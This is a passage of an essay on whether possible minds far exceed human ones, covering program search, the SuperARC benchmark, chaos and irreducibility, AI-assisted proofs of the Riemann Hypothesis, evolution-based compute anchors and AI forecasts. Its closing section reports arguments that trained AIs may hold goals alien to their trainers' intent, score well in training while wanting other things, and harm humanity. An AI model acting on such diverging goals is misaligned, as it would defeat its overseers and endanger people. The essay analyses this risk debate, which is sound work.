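| Axiom for logic | Wolfram | whether the equation implies all of Boolean logic, and its length |
| Small Turing machines | Wolfram, who catalogued every function | number of steps before halting |
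| Tone circuit | Thompson | difference in output voltage between the two tones |
| AlphaTensor | DeepMind | number of multiplications |
| AlphaDev | DeepMind | correct sorting, and program length or speed |
| Radio chips | the Princeton group | match between predicted signals and a specification |
| AlphaEvolve and similar systems | the user | whatever the evaluator computes |

In all the guided searches, people chose a narrow goal that a computer could score quickly and repeatedly. Finding a mind far more capable than ours would require a score for general ability that rewards partial progress. Tests of AI systems provide such scores for many skills, but a search can raise a test score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure.

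### SuperARC

A group led by Hector Zenil of King's College London has proposed a score that doesn't depend on human skills. Their paper, *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026), tests whether a language model can recover the program behind a sequence. The idea is that a short program that reproduces the data has captured its pattern and can predict what comes next. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil compared this to science, where a compact model of planetary motion replaces a long list of observations.

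The main test asks for a formula that reproduces each of 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues sort the answers into four groups. A correct answer can be a genuine formula, a list of the positions of the 1s, or a plain copy of the sequence. All other answers are wrong. The score is:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of genuine formulas, position lists and copies. Each δ is between 0 and 1 and rises as the answers become simpler compared with the sequences. A model that only copies can't score above 0.01, and a perfect model would score 1. The table shows results for some of the 28 language models listed.

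| Model | Genuine formulas | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-Mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.004 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 and Grok 4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

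Fifteen of the 28 models, including most of the newer ones, got every sequence wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can improve on tests designed around human abilities while getting worse at finding the rule behind a sequence. Scores rose when the test included sequences of whole numbers. The team attributes this to the models having memorised familiar sequences and formulas, so it left whole-number sequences out of the main ranking.

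A separate experiment tested how well three forecasting models could predict the last digit of binary sequences, some structured and some random. On the structured ones, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50% expected from guessing.

The main ranking is a doubtful measure of distance from superintelligence. The only system with a perfect score is the group's own method, listed together with AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run. The method runs a very large number of small Turing machines and records how often each short string appears, on the principle that simple strings appear more often. It then cuts longer sequences into blocks and looks up each block in those records. The paper says this method "would achieve perfect scores" and that it excels "by design". The same method also measures the complexity of the language models'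 answers, so the models are scored partly by the method ranked above them.

The winning method is itself a form of enumeration and, according to the paper, requires a great deal of computation. For long sequences it uses ordinary statistics instead, because nobody can run all the programs that might have produced them. Its perfect score on short sequences therefore gives no reason to think it could find a large program, let alone a mind.

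The scoring also penalises some good answers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues class their binary sequences as either structured or random. For a random sequence, a program that prints it is close to the shortest possible, but the scoring formula gives that answer less than a hundredth of a point, hardly more than a wrong answer gets. A model that tries and fails to find a formula for the sequence scores lower than one that copies it, which may explain part of the apparent decline in newer models. These models could presumably copy a short string if asked, so their 100% failure rate may reflect how they read the prompt more than what they can do.

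The test used the simplest possible prompt, with no worked examples, and gave the models none of the repeated feedback that AlphaEvolve provides. A language model that is poor at finding a program in one attempt can still be useful in a search that runs thousands of attempts and keeps the best. The newest models in the ranking also date from late 2025.

Zenil takes a more moderate view in the Nautilus interview than the ranking suggests. He says the researchers who expected pattern matching and more data to produce general intelligence are "more right than I believed at the beginning". He also points out that the systems behind recent proofs of old mathematical problems combined language models with software that works with explicit symbols and rules.

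## Whether the unexplored space contains minds far more capable than ours

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that minds far more capable than ours could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

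A mind could be far more capable than ours by running faster, without being a new kind of mind. Bostrom gives the example of a detailed simulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times the speed of the original, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Nobody has simulated a human brain at any speed, but electronics are so much faster than neurons that no known law of physics rules out such a fast simulation. Collective superintelligence doesn't need a new kind of mind either. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of it, and an AI company can copy its best system as often as its hardware allows.

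Most of the disagreement is about quality. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If not, dogs lack something that speed can't supply, and people may lack something too.

### Whether humans are close to the minimum

Yudkowsky argues that humans are close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilisation. Brains evolved gradually, so the first lineage to reach the necessary level would have only just reached it. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, and the roughly 500 generations since have given selection little time to improve the brain. Bostrom makes the same argument and concludes that humans fill this niche because they got there first, not because they are especially well suited to it.

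This places humans near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation, but we can't tell from it how far up the range goes. If extra intelligence takes far more resources just above the human level, the first species to build a civilisation would also be close to the most intelligent species possible.

The timing is also less clear than the argument requires. Anatomically modern humans lived without farming for most of their 300,000 years. Climate, small populations or a lack of accumulated knowledge may have delayed it. If so, the date of the first cities is weak evidence of how intelligent their builders had to be.

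### What Wolfram expects from bigger brains

In his 2025 essay, Wolfram works out what a bigger brain could do with its extra concepts, working memory and pockets of reducibility. Its language could replace many phrases with single words, as technical jargon does. Speakers would communicate faster, but they would take longer to learn the words and find it harder to express small differences in meaning. Artificial neural networks can already contain millions of concepts, most of which have no name in any human language. Wolfram doesn't know whether these concepts are useful outside the network that formed them.

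Memory is easier to quantify. Wolfram's rule of thumb is that a neural network can remember a few times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as it has connection strengths, so a network with a trillion of them could remember a few trillion tokens. A person who spent eight hours a day reading at 250 words a minute would read about three billion words in 70 years, roughly a thousandth as many.

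Wolfram thinks breadth of knowledge matters most for "grand analogies", which apply an idea from one field to a distant one. Nobody can now learn even the basics of every specialty, so he expects AI systems or bigger brains to find connections that people miss.

He also suggests that bigger brains could control more complicated bodies and machines. People can fly helicopters, but they couldn't control quadcopters until digital flight controllers took over most of the work. A millipede's brain seems to support only a couple of patterns of leg movement, and a bigger brain might allow many more.

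It is less certain that a bigger brain would gain much from abstraction. Wolfram's programming language has commands that operate on other commands, and he found that people usually need months or years with particular cases before they can use such a command comfortably. A bigger brain might learn faster. But he also reports that most higher abstractions don't feel "structurally different" once one understands them, because familiar patterns of reasoning still apply. His experience therefore suggests that a bigger brain would use higher abstractions than we do without thinking in a wholly different way.

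A larger brain alone isn't enough to make a mind more capable. On Into the Impossible, host Brian Keating asked why whales aren't building rockets, since a sperm whale's brain is six times larger than a human's. In his essay, Wolfram compares brains by their size relative to the sensory input they handle, which favours humans over whales. Whales also have no hands, so their lack of rockets is weak evidence about their intelligence.

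### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that no mind can be qualitatively more capable than a human one, because humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Understanding, he reasons, is a kind of computation, and a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation. A mind that understood something people could never understand, even with unlimited time and memory, would have to do something that no computation can do. Other minds could therefore surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend their own with computers.

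A common objection is that running a program isn't the same as understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. Someone who worked through every step of a superintelligence's reasoning with a pencil might likewise reach its conclusion without understanding why it was true.

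Deutsch thinks that people understand things by guessing explanations and criticising them, rather than by simulating other minds, and that this process has no limit. The universality of computers doesn't prove this further claim about human creativity. A dog's brain may also be able to carry out any computation in some technical sense, yet dogs don't produce explanations. Deutsch answers that evolution crossed a threshold between other animals and humans, and that there is no further threshold above it.

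The best evidence for this is how much people have explained, from atoms to galaxies. But Wolfram pointed out on the podcast that scientists tend to study what their methods can handle. Newton studied the motion of solid objects, where his mathematics worked well, and would have been "completely stuck" if he had started with fluids. People may not notice what they fail to explain, because they are in what Wolfram called "the prison of what human minds deal with".

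Even if Deutsch is right, the unexplored space could still contain minds far more capable than ours, because a task that takes a machine a day and a person a million years is in practice beyond human reach.

### How much further a better mind could predict

Irreducibility suggests another limit, one that would apply to machines as well as people. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, holds that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, interprets this as a claim that a superhuman engineer is impossible because even small parts of the world are too hard to simulate.

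Casado also cites the history of self-driving cars. After one won a US government race in the early 2000s, many people thought the problem was nearly solved. Twenty years and almost $100 billion later, he said, self-driving cars still cost three times as much to operate as Uber's service. But irreducibility can't explain that delay, since people drive without simulating the traffic around them.

Prediction is difficult for at least two different reasons, and a better mind would gain very different amounts in each case. One of them is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. Take a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, double it and drop whatever appears before the point:

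```
0.1011001...
0.011001...
0.11001...
0.1001...
```

Each step deletes the first digit, so someone who has measured ten digits can forecast ten steps and then knows nothing. If each step takes a day, the error doubles daily. For any system of this kind, the length of a useful forecast is:

T = τ log₂(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and τ is the time the error takes to double. With a doubling time of one day and an initial error of one part in a thousand, the forecast lasts about ten days. An instrument a million times more precise extends it to 30 days. Each extra decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 days to the forecast.

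This system is chaotic but not irreducible. Anyone who knew all the digits could find the state at step 1,000 directly by dropping the first thousand digits. By contrast, Rule 30's starting row is known exactly, but nobody has found a general shortcut to its later rows. Each row is two cells wider than the last, so computing the first t rows takes about t² cell updates. A million times as many updates therefore gives a thousand times as many rows.

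The table compares these cases with a search through every program of a given length. The forecaster in the first row has instruments precise to one part in a thousand. The computer in the other two rows can make about 10^12 updates or tests.

| Task | What limits it | Reach at first | Reach with a million times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a chaotic system whose errors double daily | precision of measurement | 10 days | 30 days |
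| Running rule 30 from a single 1 | number of cell updates | 1 million rows | 1 billion rows |
| Trying every program of a given length | number of tests | 40 bits | 60 bits |

So Casado is right that a vastly better mind would gain little on some problems. But a faster mind can run an irreducible process further, so irreducibility limits some minds less than others. The biggest gains would come from problems with undiscovered shortcuts, and none of these three tasks is known to have any.

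### The debate between Wolfram and Yudkowsky

In November 2024, Wolfram and Yudkowsky spent more than four hours discussing whether AI threatens human survival. According to the programme notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, the part on irreducibility and probabilistic prediction lasted only about three and a half minutes. They then spent about 20 minutes on whether to explain an AI's behaviour by its goals or by its mechanisms, and about another 20 on whether people can predict complex systems well enough to make them safe.

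Listeners disagreed about when Wolfram and Yudkowsky began to engage with each other. The LessWrong forum post *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion* describes the first hour as frustrating because Wolfram kept raising questions that Yudkowsky had written about at length in 2008, but says Wolfram's questions became relevant in the second hour. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) places the start of their engagement in the fourth hour, when they were discussing goals.

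We can reconstruct Wolfram and Yudkowsky's disagreement about prediction from their other work. Wolfram holds that the world is full of irreducible processes, so any mind will keep meeting events it couldn't foresee. Yudkowsky's 2008 essays use chess to show why this doesn't make all minds equally capable. A weak player can't predict world champion Garry Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, but the weak player can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

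No player or computer can examine most of the possible continuations of a chess game, but the better player still wins by judging positions more accurately. Irreducibility therefore limits how well anyone can play, but it doesn't make all players equal.

A capable mind can also choose to rely on things it can predict. Engineers design aircraft without calculating the path of every air molecule, because predicting the average flow is enough. Relatedly, Shapira defines intelligence as the ability to hit small, valuable targets in exponentially large search spaces. Such a search only has to find one design that works, so it doesn't need to predict what every design would do.

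Control is often easier than prediction too. Suppose a system's distance from a chosen state doubles every second. If a controller measures that distance to within a millimetre each second and corrects for it, at most a millimetre of error remains, which grows to at most two millimetres before the next correction. The controller can keep the system within two millimetres indefinitely, although it couldn't forecast an uncorrected system for more than a few seconds. A quadcopter's flight controller similarly corrects the aircraft many times a second without predicting each gust of wind.

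This reply establishes that a mind could outperform people in an irreducible world, but not by how much. Flight controllers are simple devices, and some systems are too large for anyone to push back into place. A plan that depends on a long chain of unpredictable events will fail for any mind that can't observe the results and adjust.

In his later essay, Wolfram accepts much of this, although he says that full irreducibility will always "ultimately overpower" even bigger brains. The remaining disagreement is about how many useful pockets of reducibility people have missed. Wolfram writes that he doesn't think we have any way to know how many concepts would be useful. Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps, and a computer can check it.

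### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The first signs came from problems with known answers. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. As QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the level saturated. But mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score can't show that a model has gone beyond human mathematicians.

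Problems that nobody has solved are a better test. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open ones, but Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. AI systems have since helped to produce new proofs for some of the problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The unsolved question was whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth or can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved part of the problem, and that the effort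 involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems.

Others describe the result as a full solution, including Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who says in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that "Navier-Stokes fell". The Clay Mathematics Institute is more cautious. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 still refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled and says the institute is following how mathematicians' understanding develops.

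The effort uses 10,000 systems, so it looks more like Bostrom's collective superintelligence than a single mind of higher quality. A theorem about whether flows stay smooth is what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility, and it does not allow anyone to forecast a particular turbulent flow.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is another Millennium Prize Problem. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers in a way that formulas can only approximate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, while Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula gives about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The size of such errors depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these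 zeros lie on a single line, called the critical line.

In August 2026, mathematicians could prove only that slightly more than 5/12 of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, then used the company's AI model Claude to raise this to slightly more than 2/3. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of asking Claude to prove the whole Riemann hypothesis, which it couldn't do at the time.

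Ye then found a new proof based on much older papers by Enrico Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu, and asked whether people could have reached the 2/3 result 26 years before Claude. If so, human brains were capable of finding it, but nobody had tried the right combination. Wolfram expects a mind with more knowledge to notice missed connections of this kind.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, developed with an internal version of Claude in about six weeks. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran the proof through several independent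 checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

Correct code could still prove the wrong statement or rely on a hidden assumption. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the verifiers found that Alpöge's theorem matched the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised version for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

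The proof's logic has therefore been checked about as thoroughly as anyone could want, but the Clay Institute has not yet decided on the prize. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In its December statement, the institute accepted that a formally verified proof exists and said that understanding it will be "arduous".

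### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

In his announcement, Alpöge says the argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. The method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

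The method depends on derivatives to detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers have nothing quite like a derivative. Alpöge says he guided the search towards a setting where something else could replace the derivative. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The chain needs about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand for the primes up to one million.

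Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used. This is evidence that Claude combined more specialised knowledge than one very good mathematician could. But this is his own account, and Claude compiled its timeline. The Lean check confirms that the proof is correct but doesn't show who contributed what. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, and we can't tell whether it later succeeded because of a better model, Alpöge's direction or the extra time.

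The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", in a comment reported in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years without AI, released a 940-page manuscript with a different approach. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If he or someone else can complete it without AI, then people were capable of proving the hypothesis unaided.

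Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who responded that sceptics could dismiss earlier successes by saying the problems happened to be easy for AI, but that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

That condition matters because Lean gives a search fast, exact feedback on each step, while a biology experiment may take months and a political decision may never have a clear result. The proof is strong evidence that AI can exceed leading experts where such feedback exists, but much weaker evidence about abilities that nobody can score as precisely.

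### Whether this is an alien mind

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has used the phrase "alien mind", which could mean a mind whose workings people don't recognise or one that reaches results people never could. A system can have one property without the other. The image generators that Wolfram damaged became stranger but no more capable, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person without seeming mysterious.

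The 17 million lines of Lean look alien partly because formal proofs are usually much longer than the versions people write. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Someone working full time at ten seconds a line would need about 24 years to read all 17 million. Much of the length also turned out to be unnecessary. Datta reports that one team reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks to read at the same speed.

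On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), the note explains the argument's central mechanism without the computational detail, drawing on a simplification by Sernau and an explanatory guide by Michael Rubinstein. This progress within two weeks favours Deutsch's view. Claude may have found the argument faster than people could, but people seem able to understand its main idea once someone explains it.

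The proof uses Stepanov's method and theta lifts, which humans invented, and Claude learned mathematics from what people had written. The proof therefore appears to combine human ideas in an unexplored way rather than use a kind of reasoning foreign to human brains.

An unreadable proof would not by itself show that a superior mind wrote it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking well over a thousand cases. Nobody could comfortably check them all by hand, but the computer was only following instructions. Kontorovich makes a related distinction between accepting the Riemann proof and understanding it. He expects to agree with a computer's verdict because it is "way pickier" than he is, but he says he will understand the proof only after working through it himself.

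Logic guarantees that some results are beyond human reach. No formula can give, from the length of any provable statement of arithmetic, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length, and no program can do this for all statements of arithmetic. Some fairly short statements must therefore have no proof short enough for a person to read, even in the most compressed form. A machine could presumably find and check proofs of some of these statements.

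Such a theorem would be a clear case of something a machine could reach and brains can't. No one could shorten its proof, unlike the Riemann proof, which shrank by a factor of more than 200 within days. But we can't determine from logic whether any such theorem would be useful, or whether a mind that could hold its proof would also be better at science, engineering or anything else people care about.

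## What the claim implies for AI timelines and AI goals

People who forecast AI have relied more on the small part of the space that evolution explored than on the rest. Mutation and selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of the problem, and several writers conclude that engineers can produce it too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this situation to the time before aeroplanes, when birds, bats and insects were already proof that flight was possible.

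*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In one, creating intelligence can't be extremely difficult for engineers if blind evolution did it. In the other, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Both versions assume that human intelligence wasn't hard for evolution to find, and the fact that humans exist doesn't establish that alone.

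### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and the intelligent beings there would see that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet. They would see the same thing if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, because observers exist only where intelligence has evolved.

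How far the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and 1,000 if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the first factor and makes heads and tails equally likely.

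The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more planets would then contain observers like us. But it would favour that view even if the biological evidence against it were overwhelming, which many people find hard to accept. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence isn't evidence either way, so we need evidence that observers wouldn't be guaranteed to see.

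Convergent evolution provides some evidence about how much luck it took for intelligence to evolve. Observers are bound to find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they needn't find clever octopuses, crows and elephants on other branches of the tree. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Complex learning and tool use evolved more than once among its descendants, so evolving them probably didn't require extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say happened only once, or the steps from a crow's abilities to a person's.

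The timing of evolution also provides evidence about how many unlikely steps led to humans. The physicist Brandon Carter considered "hard steps", which would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. If a planet completes n such steps in time, the chance that it finished them within the first fraction x of its habitable period is roughly x^n. Humans appeared after about four fifths of Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%. With 100 steps it is about one in five billion, so evolution probably didn't need a long series of lucky accidents. But the calculation puts no limit on how unlikely each step was. One step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would fit the timing as well as a much easier one.

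Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't severely weaken the evolutionary argument, and that seems reasonable for human-level intelligence. But evolution on Earth has produced nothing above the human level, so we can't use the argument to estimate how hard it would be to find a far more capable mind.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to put a number on the cost of repeating evolution's search. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy on a huge scale. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. She used three inputs:

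- Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds.
- On average, about 10^21 animals with very small nervous systems were alive at any time.
- Each performed about 10^4 operations a second, a guess based on a nematode worm with about 7,500 synapses.

Multiplying the last two gives 10^25 operations a second, and multiplying that by the time gives 10^41 operations in total. Larger brains add little to this total. Seven billion people at 10^15 operations a second each would add 7 × 10^24, less than the worms' rate, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none. Kurian's figure for the firing of neurons in all animals, 10^40, is close to Cotra's.

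Shulman and Bostrom earlier estimated that repeating evolution within a year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, although their stated inputs put the lower end nearer 10^34. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs. They expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for disease resistance, but couldn't tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5 or 25 orders of magnitude.

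The evolution anchor was only a small part of Cotra's forecast. Her other anchors used the size of the human brain or genome, or the computation a brain does as a person grows up. The "horizon" of a brain-sized network is how much experience it takes to measure whether the network did well.

| Anchor | Median operations needed with 2020 methods | Probability Cotra gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10^28 | 5% |
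| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The largest published estimate for a real training run, as of September 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4. There seem to be no public estimates for the closed models of 2026. Evolution's total of 10^41 operations is 200 trillion times larger. At Cotra's estimated rate of 10^25 operations a second, animal brains performed as many operations every 50 seconds as Grok 4's training used. If training runs grew 3.6-fold every year, they would take about 26 years to reach evolution's total.

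AI systems write software and help prove theorems after training with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, so evolution's total is a poor guide to the minimum these abilities require. Cotra expected evolution to be wasteful. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its environment can feed, which may be far more than an efficient search needs, and survival often depends on luck.

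However, AI models learn from text that evolved brains produced, so they start with many of the results of evolution's search. The small amount of compute needed to train them therefore doesn't show that finding intelligence from scratch would take little compute.

The anchor could also be too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates that add the cost of simulating the animals' surroundings. An estimate based on thermodynamics is 10^45 operations, and an estimate for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule is 10^60. The selection effect could raise the anchor by as much as six orders of magnitude. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, a search that imitated evolution would need about a million attempts, or 10^47 operations. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) also warns that the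 error could be many orders of magnitude, which makes the anchor less persuasive as an independent check.

None of these figures depends on how many programs are possible. The anchor measures how much work evolution did before it succeeded. If program space were a trillion times larger but evolution had taken the same route through it, the anchor would still be 10^41.

### What current forecasts use

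Cotra combined her anchors with projections of spending, computer prices and algorithmic progress. Her forecast centred on the 2050s for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes this date as no longer plausible and examines what went wrong.

The main error was in the expected rate of algorithmic improvement. Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image recognition and assumed progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower than in that study. The retrospective uses John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the improvement was closer to 200%. Together with growth in computing power, this increased the effective computation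 available for training 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is about a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one.

Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Crox put the corrected rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

The choice of anchors mattered much less. Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 instead of Cotra's 10^41, but the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. So we can't learn much about whether evolution is a good yardstick from the forecast's mistake or from correcting it.

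Newer forecasts often rely on what AI systems can already do. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and several estimates from that spring put the doubling time at about four months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. At four months per doubling, going from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, would take 3.3 doublings, or just over a year.

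That calculation assumes the trend continues, and METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, the median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. Some of those surveyed may have considered the space of possible minds. But neither the trend calculations nor Cotra's model uses the size of that space as an input, so proof that it was far larger than anyone had thought wouldn't change the dates they produce.

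### The argument from possible minds to alien goals

The size of the space matters more directly in arguments about what advanced AI will want. In a 2008 essay on the design space of minds, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI will resemble people just because every mind we know well is human. He considered all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about every such mind has about 2^(1 trillion) chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

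The range of possible computation beyond what evolution has explored is a good reason to doubt that all intelligent minds must be kind. But we can't work out how likely an unkind mind is just from the fact that it's possible.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) sets out the usual counting argument before criticising it. The argument is that a superintelligent AI's goals will come from a vast space of possible goals, only a tiny part of which is compatible with human survival, so unless training strongly favours that part, the AI's goals will probably lie outside it.

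Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises the book as arguing that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The book supports this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having surviving descendants, yet people invented contraception. On the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI may want something other than what its trainers intended because there are "many ways to perform well in training".

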